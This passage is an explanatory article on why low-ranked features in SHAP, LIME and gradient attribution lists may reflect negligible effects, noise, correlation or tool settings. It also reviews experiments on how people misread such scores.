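# Over-interpretation of low-ranked features in explanations of AI models

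## What does a low score in a ranked explanation list mean?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of an AI model. They give each feature of the input, such as a word in a hotel review or the age in a patient's record, a number called an attribution score for how far it pushed the output up or down. A software tool then sorts the features by the absolute size of their scores and displays them, largest first, often as a bar chart. Developers use explanations like these to debug models, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) also mentions uses in medicine and in detecting discrimination.

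Features at the bottom of a ranked explanation list often made almost no difference to the output. They appear in the same type and with the same kind of bar as the features above them, so a reader may think they are reasons for the output too. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the low score means, which depends on how the method calculated it.

### How SHAP and LIME produce a score

Most attribution scores are based on removing a feature and seeing how the model's output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fitted 26 existing methods into this scheme, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most popular. The methods differ in how they remove features and how they combine the results of many removals into one score per feature.

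Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It rests on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the features are the players. Let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the output to expect from someone's knowing only the features in a subset S. The Shapley value of feature i is then

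$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the change in the expected output when feature i joins the features already in S. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all the features are shuffled into a random order. The whole sum is therefore an average, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe as the expected marginal contribution of a feature over random orders of arrival. For a review, this is like turning its words face up one at a time, in shuffled order, and noting how much each new word changes the expected output. A word's score is the average change it makes over all possible shuffles. The baseline is the expected output before any word is turned up, and the baseline plus all the scores equals the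 model's actual output.

The averaging matters because a feature's contribution can depend on which features have already been added. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, with a reference point where both are 0. The first input added contributes nothing, since 1 times 0 is still 0, and the second contributes the full 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a score of ½.

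Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders. An exact calculation can use subsets instead, of which there are 1,024, but that number doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Unless a model's structure allows a shortcut, the tools estimate the scores from a sample.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain a model's output for one text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, with one weight per word. Copies closer to the original text count for more in the fit. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. The linear model may describe the original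 model badly in general but can still describe it well around this one text. The word weights are the scores, and the list includes at most K words.

A LIME score and a SHAP score of the same size can mean different things. Ribeiro and colleagues fit LIME's linear model to the probability of a class. SHAP's *waterfall plot* example, which explains a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, uses log-odds (explained in the next example). A score of 0.08 corresponds to eight percentage points on the probability scale and at most about two on the log-odds scale.

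### A ten-word example

In an invented example, a sentiment model, which classifies text as positive or negative, receives the hotel review "Staff were friendly but the room was filthy and cold". Its output is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of "positive". A log-odds value of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a value below 0 means "negative" is the more likely label. Contributions add up in log-odds but not in probabilities, so SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* example converts probabilities into log-odds. The model in this example is also additive, meaning that each word contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other words. The baseline is +0.30.

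| Rank | Word | Score (log-odds) | Probability of "positive" without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | filthy | −2.10 | 46.3% |
| 2 | cold | −0.80 | 19.0% |
| 3 | friendly | +0.65 | 5.2% |
| 4 | but | −0.25 | 11.9% |
| 5 | room | −0.08 | 10.2% |
| 6 | staff | +0.05 | 9.1% |
| 7 | was | −0.04 | 9.9% |
| 8 | the | +0.03 | 9.3% |
| 9 | and | −0.02 | 9.7% |
| 10 | were | +0.01 | 9.4% |

The ten scores sum to −2.55. Adding the baseline gives an output of −2.25, which corresponds to a 9.5% probability of "positive". Removing a word subtracts its score from the output. Removing "filthy" raises the output to −0.15 and the probability to 46%. Removing the six lowest-ranked words together raises the probability only to 10.0%. The top four words account for 94% of the total absolute score (3.80 of 4.03).

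A reader of this explanation would probably see all ten words. According to its documentation, LIME shows at most ten features for tabular data by default, in decreasing order of absolute weight. SHAP's waterfall chart also defaults to ten, and groups the smallest features together at the bottom only when the model has more than ten.

SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* explains a real additive sentiment model, which classifies film reviews with about 85% accuracy. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where βᵢ is the model's weight on the feature and xᵢ − E[xᵢ] is the difference between the feature's value and its average. This has two consequences that the hotel example doesn't show. First, words that are absent from a review also get scores, and the absence of "bad" can count for as much as the presence of another word.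 Second, a score can be small either because the weight is small or because the value is close to average, even if the weight is large. In a lending model, income could rank last for an applicant with an average income and first for an applicant whose income is far from average.

The subtraction in the table assumes the model is additive. Günther and colleagues show that in an additive model each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, but they add that expecting a model to be additive is unrealistic in practice. In language, for example, "not" changes what "good" contributes. In the two-input multiplication above, each input has a score of ½, yet setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 1. When a model isn't additive, a score is an average over many situations, and removing the feature from the input being explained can change the output by more or less than the score.

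### Negligible, unused or unresolved

A feature's rank alone does not show how much it matters. In a list of the top four words, "but" would come last, even though its score is more than three times that of "room", which the list would leave out. A low rank also does not show whether a feature's effect is real but too small to matter, absent, or indistinguishable from calculation error.

A negligible feature has a real effect, but one smaller than a threshold that someone must set for the decision at hand. Suppose the hotel's owner cares only about changes of two percentage points or more. Then "filthy", "cold", "friendly" and "but" are the main drivers, and "room", which moves the probability by 0.7 points, is negligible. The other five words are also negligible, even in combination, because no selection from the six lowest words can move the probability outside the range from 8.8% to 10.8%.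 This applies only to this review and this output. If the other words had left the model at exactly 50%, the same −0.08 for "room" would have lowered the probability to 48%, which is nearly three times the change and crosses the line between the two labels.

A feature is unused if the model's output never depends on it. Under the dummy axiom of Shapley's rule, a player who adds nothing to any group gets exactly zero. If the sentiment model's output never depended on the word "were", an exact calculation would give that word a score of 0, as long as the method fills in missing words without regard to the words still present.

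A score of zero does not justify concluding that the model does not use a feature. Suppose the reference point in the multiplication model moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The first input now has the same value in the reference as in the actual case, so revealing it changes nothing, and Sarpong and Commey get scores of 0 and 1 instead of ½ and ½. Yet the model depends on the first input as much as before. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further and gives cases in which SHAP assigns importance to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. It uses "relevant" in a logical sense, for a feature that belongs to some minimal set of values that suffices to fix the prediction. This is a stricter criterion than the one behind Shapley's average, and one can doubt that a single score should capture both.

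A score is unresolved when noise in its calculation makes it impossible to distinguish from zero. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, point out that SHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so a second run on the same input can produce a different ranking. The hotel example assumes exact scores. If a tool had estimated them with a margin of ±0.03, we could not determine the signs of the scores for "and" and "were", or which word ranked higher.

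A score can be informative even when its margin of error includes both positive and negative values. If the word "were" in a hotel review scores +0.01 with a margin of ±0.03, its true score lies between −0.02 and +0.04. Every value in that range is far too small to matter to the hotel's owner, so one can safely call the word unimportant without knowing whether it raised or lowered the model's output. With a margin of ±0.50, the same score of +0.01 could belong to one of the main influences on the output. An ordinary ranked list prints the score without the margin, so readers can't tell these two cases apart.

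### Two ways to over-interpret "room"

Over-interpretation means giving a feature more influence, or a more definite role, than its score supports. (The word also has an unrelated use: Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, apply it to image classifiers that reach confident decisions from fragments meaningless to humans.)

The definition covers two errors, one of which is overestimating the size of a feature's influence. "Room" has a score one twenty-sixth that of "filthy" and makes up 2% of the absolute total. A reader might well still name it among the reasons for the negative label, because it ranks fifth of ten and is a plausible thing for a hotel review to depend on.

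The other error, which a reader can make without making the first, is to invent a reason for the score. A reader may correctly understand that "room" had a slightly negative score, but then conclude that the model must have learned that guests who mention their room are usually complaining, or that it applies a higher standard to rooms than to staff. Either explanation could be true, but a score of −0.08 for one review supports neither.

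Readers who judge words by plausibility can overlook the main drivers of a prediction, as well as overrate apt words, such as "room", that have negligible influence. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words that drove one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

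Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, expect readers to fill the gaps in an explanation with their own ideas of what is plausible, by analogy with human reasoning. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes something similar. Participants often read the displayed rank and effect of features correctly, but four of them then treated the sign and size of a score as evidence of which way to change the feature. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them".

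That inference can be wrong. In a heart disease model that Günther and colleagues examined, the SHAP values for age rose with age among patients similar to the one being explained, but raising that patient's age while holding everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. The scores of other features can also change with age, and a chart of the age scores alone doesn't show those changes. Neither work singled out low-ranked features, so applying the findings to them is an extrapolation. It seems a fair one for the invented reason, since a reader can make up an explanation for a score of −0.08 at least as easily as for a score of −2.10.

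## Why do features that hardly matter get a score at all?

A small score may reflect a small effect. In the hotel review, "room" scored −0.08 because the word lowered the invented model's output by exactly that much. But small scores can also come from random error in the calculation, correlations between features or the tool's settings. Some of these can give a score even to a feature that the model never uses.

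### Random error

The most straightforward way to estimate a Shapley value, according to *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023), is Shapley sampling, which averages the changes that a feature makes over M random shuffles instead of all the possible ones. If Sᵐ is the set of features that come before feature j in shuffle m, the estimated score is

$$\hat{\phi}_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[v(S^m\cup\{j\})-v(S^m)\bigr]$$

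The estimate is an average of M independent draws, so its standard error is s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the individual changes. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and 100 shuffles, the standard error is 0.06, so the estimate will typically miss the true score by about that much. Halving the standard error takes four times as many shuffles.

Sorting the features by absolute size makes this error look like influence. Suppose a word raises the output by 0.6 in half of all possible shuffles and lowers it by 0.6 in the other half. Its true score is 0 and its spread is 0.6. If six words in a review behave like this, and their errors are independent and roughly normal, each estimate has a probability of 0.891 of staying within ±0.096, and all six do so with a probability of 0.891⁶, or 50%. So half the time, the largest of six scores that should all be 0 exceeds 0.096 in absolute size.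 In the hotel review, a score of that size would rank fifth, ahead of "room". A second run would put a different one of the six words first five times out of six, and its sign would be random. Reducing the 0.096 to 0.01 would take about 9,200 shuffles.

The six words in this example do affect the output, although their effects cancel. If the model doesn't use a feature at all, Shapley sampling can give it a score of exactly 0, however few shuffles the tool runs. This happens when the tool replaces the missing features with values drawn independently of the features present, and uses the same replacements before and after adding the unused feature. The model then gives the same output both times, so every recorded change is 0, and so is the average.

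KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, has no such guarantee when it works from a sample. It runs the model on a random selection of feature subsets and estimates all the scores at once with a weighted regression. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the features' contributions add up, the estimates are exact once the sampled subsets are varied enough for the regression to have a single solution. If features interact, the regression cannot fit every subset, and the resulting error can give an unused feature a nonzero score. For one prediction of a person's income, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that most of the estimation error came from random variation and little from bias, so repeating the calculation exposes most of the problem. A method proposed in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) never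 draws the same subset twice, so the error disappears once every subset has been drawn.

In practice, the size of the error depends on the number of features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on an income model with 12 features, using 1,500 sampled subsets per explanation. The score for age typically moved by 0.03 percentage points of probability from one run to the next, which is negligible for almost any purpose. A 100-word text is harder to score accurately, because the same number of model runs would have to yield 100 scores instead of 12.

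LIME does not give unused features a score of exactly zero either, unless a setting forces small weights to zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that an unused feature's weight approaches 0 as the number of altered copies grows, for models that add or multiply separate functions of each feature. With a finite number of copies, such as LIME's default of 5,000 for tabular data, some random error remains. Limiting the list to K words does not necessarily remove it. If K is ten and only three words matter to the model, up to seven of the listed words can have scores that are only noise.

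A score of zero can be misleading too. Patel notes that KernelSHAP's default settings include a feature-selection step that can return exact zeros for the features it drops. Such a zero is weaker evidence than one from an exact calculation.

Language models often add randomness of their own, because they draw each token from a probability distribution. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. When the output varies, a sentence in the prompt that the model didn't use can get a score just because the model worded its answer differently the second time.

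*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) tests an attribution tool by inserting an irrelevant sentence into a programming prompt, for example one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. The test includes only prompts for which the insertion left the model's output unchanged, and the sentence is expected to score close to 0. This is a sensible check, but an unchanged output for the full prompt does not prove that the sentence has no effect. A Shapley value also averages over versions of the prompt with other parts missing, and the sentence might change the output for some of those.

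### Correlation with a feature that matters

The exact zero for unused features depends on drawing replacement values without regard to the features present. Some versions of SHAP instead use conditional expectations, filling in a missing feature with values that are realistic given the features already known. An unused feature can then get a nonzero score that more sampling will not remove.

Take a model with two inputs that simply returns the first one, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. Someone who knows only x₂ should expect x₁ to be r·x₂. The expected outputs are therefore

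$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=r\,x_2,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=x_1$$

In half of the orders x₂ comes first, and it changes the expected output from 0 to r·x₂. In the other half it comes second, when x₁ has already settled the output, and it changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\,(r\,x_2-0)+\tfrac12\,(x_1-x_1)=\frac{r\,x_2}{2}$$

With r = 0.2 and x₂ = 1, the unused feature x₂ scores 0.1. The scores must add up to the output, so if x₁ is also 1, it scores 0.9, even though it is the only feature the model uses. If the tool had drawn its replacements for x₁ without regard to x₂, v({2}) would have been 0 and x₂ would have scored exactly 0.

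In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a more extreme case, where x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1 and always equal, and the model uses only one of them. When both are 1, the unused feature scores ¼, the same as the feature the model uses. So correlation can give an unused feature any rank, and weak correlations put many features at the low end of a list. In most real tables, nearly every column correlates a little with some column that matters, so a list based on conditional expectations will probably contain few exact zeros.

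Researchers disagree about whether such a score is a mistake. Janzing and colleagues think it is, because in their view a score should reflect how the output responds when someone changes an input to the algorithm, and changing x₂ does nothing. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) sets out the opposite case, which concerns proxies. A lender's model might not use applicants' ethnicity but rely heavily on their postcode. Conditional expectations would give ethnicity a non-zero score, and someone checking the model for discrimination would want to know about it.

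Ignoring correlation also has a drawback. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses the example of weight and body mass index. A tool that fills in one without regard to the other may run the model on a person who weighs 50 kg and has a body mass index of 45, which implies an adult about 1.05 m tall. The training data probably included no such person, but the model's output still counts towards the score. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, favoured conditional expectations because scores based on impossible cases can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

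Janzing and colleagues have the better argument for a reader who wants to know what the model used, because only their version guarantees a score of zero for an unused feature. A conditional score of 0.1 correctly describes what x₂ reveals about the output, but reading it as the model's use of x₂ is an error. Ordinary KernelSHAP lists largely avoid this problem, partly by accident, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, found them difficult to compute, and approximated them by treating the features as independent.

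### Baselines, gradients and bins

A score compares the actual input with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can make the score small. When LIME deletes a word from a text, some models receive an unknown-word placeholder instead. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses LIME on a simple classifier built on attention, a mechanism that weights each word's contribution to the output. There, a word's score is near zero whenever its weighted contribution is about the same as the placeholder's. A word with a low score in this setting may still affect the output, because the placeholder may itself push the output one way.

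Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Integrated gradients, one of the best known, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

$$\text{score}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A feature that the model doesn't use has a gradient of 0 everywhere on the path, so it scores exactly 0. But a typical language model uses nearly every token at least slightly, because the attention mechanism gives every token it covers a weight above zero, though sometimes a tiny one. Gradients are therefore rarely exactly zero, and nearly every token gets some score, even a comma.

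A small gradient is also poor evidence of a small effect. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a smooth function that is nearly flat on one side and rises steadily on the other, whose simplest form is f(x) = log(1 + eˣ). At x = −5 the gradient is 0.007, so a list based on gradients alone would put the feature near the bottom. Yet moving x from −5 to +5 raises the output by 5. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, but Pramanik and colleagues note that its scores depend heavily on the path and the baseline.

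Grouping a feature's values into bins can shrink its score for reasons unrelated to the model. By default, LIME sorts each numerical feature's values into bins and uses the bins instead of the exact values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that for a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the average difference between the mean of the bin that contains the value and the means of the other bins. Suppose a feature ranges evenly from −10 to 10, and its value in the case being explained is 1. With four equal bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean of 2.5 is on average 3.3 above the other means. With five equal bins, it falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose mean is 0. The other four means also average 0, so the score is 0 whatever the coefficient. LIME's bandwidth, the σ in its weighting formula, can even change a score's sign.

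Patel measured how binning affects a ranking. The model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel left the model unchanged but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin before the model received it. There were three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. Patel then used SHAP (the KernelSHAP version) and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people each time. As a control, Patel ran each tool several times on the original ages to see how much the scores varied when the inputs stayed the same.

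The largest shift came with three bins of equal width, where SHAP's score for age moved by a median of about 5% of the total attribution, far more than between runs on unchanged data. This reordered features in the middle of the ranking, and age moved by at least one place for 80% of the people. The top three features usually stayed the same, with a median overlap of 100% in every condition. With five or ten bins, LIME's shifts were no larger than the differences between two of its runs on the same data, so someone comparing two single LIME explanations could not have told the effect of binning from noise.

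Part of SHAP's shift reflects a real change in the input. With three equal-width bins, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under 41, and Patel shows that SHAP in effect explained the prediction for the person with the altered age. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one binned feature, and does not single out low-ranked features. It still gives a sense of scale, since 5% of the total absolute score in the hotel review would be 0.20, more than the score of any of the six lowest-ranked words.

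### Function words and punctuation

In text, the low end of a list often consists of function words such as "the", "of" and "and". It is hard to tell from ordinary text whether a model uses them, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered datasets so that they knew which features were informative. They gave beer reviews random positive or negative labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model could now do better than guessing only by using the articles, and theirs was more than 97% accurate. Yet when they treated its attention weights as importance scores, the articles got just 8.6% of the total, though they made up 7.9% of the words. The rest went to words that carried no information about the label.

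They then tested rationale models, which select a few words from a text and classify it from those words alone. This time the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. The models selected almost only articles, but one of the two types, which used reinforcement learning, selected some uninformative articles instead of informative ones. Anyone reading its selection would have concluded that the uninformative articles influenced the result, although the classifier ignored them.

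These results are now mainly of historical interest. The attention model was a small recurrent network, far simpler than today's language models, and a rationale selects features without ranking them, so it has no low-ranked features. Zhou and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, but on photographs of birds. SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average it still put 31% of its attribution outside the altered region of the image, where nothing could help predict the label.

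*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) calculated how much each word in three recorded stories contributed to predictions of the next word by GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2. In all three models, function words clustered near the low end, with prepositions lowest. Nouns and adjectives spread over a wide middle range. This is the clearest evidence that function words tend to rank low, although the results are averages by word type and the models are old.

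Language models can lose accuracy without these words, despite the low scores. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted them from the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5% without common function words, and to 41.5% when they deleted only articles. Deleting function words can change what a question means, so they also instructed GPT-4o to remove only words and punctuation marks that were safe to delete. Accuracy still fell, to 40.3%. All three kinds of deletion also lowered the scores of the other three models.

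Features such as "the" or a comma may get a score because models store information about earlier text at their positions. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained copies of several models to reconstruct a passage from the internal representation of its last token alone, and this worked best when that token was an article, another determiner or a punctuation mark. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2, based on setting the representations of chosen tokens to zero. In some layers, the model performed poorly when only the question mark was blanked and well when only the question mark was kept. Neither paper calculated attribution scores, but together they suggest that a small score for "the" or a comma often reflects a real effect, which is negligible in one place but noticeable when a text loses all such tokens at once. The score may also include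 some credit for earlier words whose content the model has stored there.

Content words with no obvious bearing on the output can rank high as well as low. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) compares several attribution methods on three language models fine-tuned to classify reviews. In one negative review, a customer complained of shrieking noise on a phone bought for conference calls and called the phone trash. For the Qwen3 4B model, SHAP ranked "use", "high" and "conference" first and left "trash" out of its list. For Llama 3.2 3B, integrated gradients ranked "scheduled" first.

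Joshi and colleagues judged these rankings against a list of important words that GPT-4.1 had drawn up, excluding function words. The list records which words ought to matter, but the model being explained may have used others, so a ranking that differs from the list is not necessarily wrong. Their masking test supports this. On negative reviews, integrated gradients recovered 57% of GPT-4.1's words for the Qwen model, against 69% for the researchers' new method. Yet masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 15.8%, against 10.8% for the new method. So "conference" could have influenced the output, even if it seems an odd reason.

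Pramanik and colleagues tested attribution methods by joining a passage from a story to a science passage and asking a question that only the science passage answered. On four language models, integrated gradients and several other methods gave more attribution to the story than to the words marked as supporting the answer. However, this compares a whole story with a few words, so a method that spread its scores evenly over the text would also give the story more. The result is better evidence that irrelevant words receive a lot of attribution in total than that any one of them ranks high.

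Some tools never show function words or punctuation, because their developers remove them before calculating or combining the scores. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) leaves out punctuation because it could make word scores less faithful to the text's meaning. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves out only formatting tokens, such as those that mark the start of a message, and keeps function words and punctuation because they may reflect how the model learned to reason. The findings on deleted function words are a reason to keep these words in the calculation, even if a display later hides them. A reader who sees no commas in a list of scores can't tell whether they scored low or were never scored.

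## Do people overrate low-ranked features?

The low end of a ranked list can include weak influences, unused features and noise. This does no harm if readers give these features as little weight as their low scores warrant. Experiments show that people often misjudge attribution scores, but none of these experiments tests low-ranked features separately. Some of the errors they found would make readers underrate low-ranked features.

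### Ratings of coloured words

The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments by Schuff and colleagues. They showed people sentences with each word on a red background, which was deeper for higher scores. In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers each read 150 short sentences from English reviews, supposedly labelled by a sentiment model. They rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

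The scores were in fact random, and each participant saw different ones. Since chance decided which words got the deep colours, any pattern in the ratings that colour can't explain has to come from the readers. To look for such patterns in the 7,500 ratings, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adds up possible influences on a hidden scale z:

$$z=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{rank})+\dots+u+\varepsilon$$

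Each f is a curve fitted to the data, u accounts for differences between participants, such as a tendency to give high ratings, and ε is random error. A z below −1 means a rating of 1, a z between −1 and 1.31 means a rating of 2, and a z above 9.22 means a rating of 7. One step on the rating scale is about two units of z.

Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so participants mostly read the scores as intended. But words of the same colour also got different ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Clearly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants were partly reporting how important the word would have been to them.

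Low-ranked features are often function words and punctuation marks, which are short and emotionally neutral, so these two effects should lower their ratings. The six lowest-ranked words in the hotel review have three to five letters, and none expresses a feeling. People would be more likely to overrate a word like "horrible" with a very small score.

The effect of rank is also evidence against overrating. Of two words with the same colour, the one ranked lower in its sentence by colour intensity tended to get the lower rating. A pale pink word ranks first if the rest of its sentence is paler, but if the rest is deep red, it ranks last and seems less important. One participant explained giving a light pink "Best" a 2 by pointing to the deeper reds around it. Readers who judge this way discount low-ranked words, but they may overrate the top-ranked word in a sentence where no word matters much.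 The data gave no clear sign that rank or sentiment affected ratings more for pale words than for deep red ones.

The second experiment used German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model, with 25 participants and 3,750 ratings. Word length again had an effect, but rank had no significant effect on its own, only a weak one in combination with colour. This experiment had half as many participants as the first, so it could more easily have missed a small effect.

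In the German study, the type of word also affected the ratings. Numbers scored 1.39 units higher on the hidden scale than punctuation marks of the same colour, and time expressions such as "today" scored 1.70 units higher. Each difference corresponds to roughly one rating point. Articles and similar words got about the same ratings as punctuation. A person checking a fact would look at numbers and dates, so the features most at risk of being overrated probably depend on the task.

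The third experiment replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. Sixty people gave 9,000 ratings, 3,000 of them for plainly coloured text and the rest for two other displays. Word length and rank again had significant effects, and the rank effect persisted when bars replaced the colours. The effect of sentiment was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

None of the three experiments can show that readers overrate low scores as a group, because a rating from 1 to 7 has no right answer. If someone rates "room" 2, its score of −0.08 doesn't show that 2 is too high. When two words with the same score get different ratings, at least one rating must be wrong, but the data don't show which. Schuff and colleagues recognise this and say they looked for influences on the ratings without assuming that any rating was correct.

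### Very pale colour and no colour

Participants could also leave comments, and a few were about very low scores. One person gave a symbol a 1 because it had "no color code around it at all". Another wrote, about a surname in a sentence, "It probably didn't even notice the last name". Schuff and colleagues concluded that participants seemed to treat very light colour and what looked like no colour as different in kind, although the scores form a continuous scale. They thought this could matter for communicating very low influences and left it for later work.

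In these experiments, the score set the saturation of the red. If a tool colored the hotel review this way, dividing each absolute score by the largest, "room" would get a saturation of 0.08/2.10, or 0.038, which is a faint pink (RGB 255, 245, 245). "Were" would get 0.005 (RGB 255, 254, 254), which hardly anyone could distinguish from white. The model used both words, and removing either one changes the probability of "positive" by less than one percentage point. A reader who saw the colors might still decide that it used "room" and ignored "were".

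People who read the scores this way treat a small difference as the difference between a reason and a non-reason. They give "room" too much influence and think "were" was unused when its influence was only negligible. Readers of a ranked list could make a similar mistake when they see a very short bar next to a missing one, or a printed score of 0.01 next to 0.00, but this is an extrapolation because the participants saw coloured text.

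The comments are also weak evidence. They were voluntary, and Schuff and colleagues published only a selection, so it is unclear how many participants thought this way. Both quoted comments come from people who saw no colour and gave a low importance rating. Neither shows anyone rating a pale word too highly, which is the error that matters most here.

Another comment shows the opposite error. In the sentence "Room was amazing.", the full stop was red, but one participant gave it only a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. With a real language model, lowering the score could well be wrong, because such models store information about earlier text at punctuation marks. Someone who adjusts scores by plausibility will mark down a full stop at the top of a list and may mark up a word that seems relevant at the bottom. Not everyone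 adjusted scores this way. A participant who gave a 7 in "Great Place!" noted only that redder meant more influence and that the item was "pretty red".

### Neighbouring words

The colour of one word can also affect how people rate the word next to it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. Of the 100 participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real language model. The analysis separated neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word, such as "New" and "York", from neighbours that don't.

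They found that a strongly coloured neighbour can raise a word's rating (assimilation) or lower it (contrast). With random scores, neighbours outside the word's phrase produced contrast. A left-hand neighbour in the same phrase produced assimilation, but only for words with a medium colour. With SHAP scores, the right-hand neighbour in the same phrase produced assimilation for words with low scores.

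That last result comes closer than any other from these rating experiments to showing that people overrate low-ranked features. If "ice" has a low score in "ice hockey" and "hockey" has a high one, readers would tend to rate "ice" higher than its own colour warrants. This isn't clearly a mistake, because a model may well respond to the phrase as a unit, in which case the way the score is split between the two words means little. Contrast would make a weak word seem even weaker when it is next to a strong, unrelated one.

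The evidence for these neighbour effects is modest. With random scores, three of the four tests were significant (p = 0.002, 0.038 and 0.049), but only the first would remain so after a standard correction for four tests. Assimilation also came from different sides in the two groups, which Jacovi and colleagues tentatively attribute to dependence among SHAP scores. They describe the study as a proof that such influences exist in one common setting.

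Jacovi and colleagues also tested for the rank effect. The table lists the four experiments that used plainly coloured text and have a test result available. The p-value is the probability of seeing a rank effect at least as strong as the one observed if rank made no difference.

| Experiment | Participants | Ratings | Scores shown | Lower rating for lower rank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues, English reviews | 50 | 7,500 | Random | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
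| Schuff and colleagues, German sentences | 25 | 3,750 | Random | No (p = 0.70) |
| Schuff and colleagues, English reviews | 60 | 3,000 | Integrated gradients | Yes (p = 0.0002) |
| Jacovi and colleagues, Wikipedia | 64 | About 9,600 | Random | No (p = 0.115) |

Both positive results come from reviews and both negative ones from fact-checking. The difference might be due to chance, or to the reviews' shorter sentences, which make it easier to compare every word with every other. Either way, none of the experiments found that a low rank raises a word's rating.

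### Questions with a right answer

Quizzes avoid the main weakness of the rating scale because their answers are right or wrong. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people in the United Kingdom four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. One was a bar chart of feature importance, sorted from highest to lowest. The chart described the model as a whole, unlike the lists discussed so far, which each explain a single output. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning.

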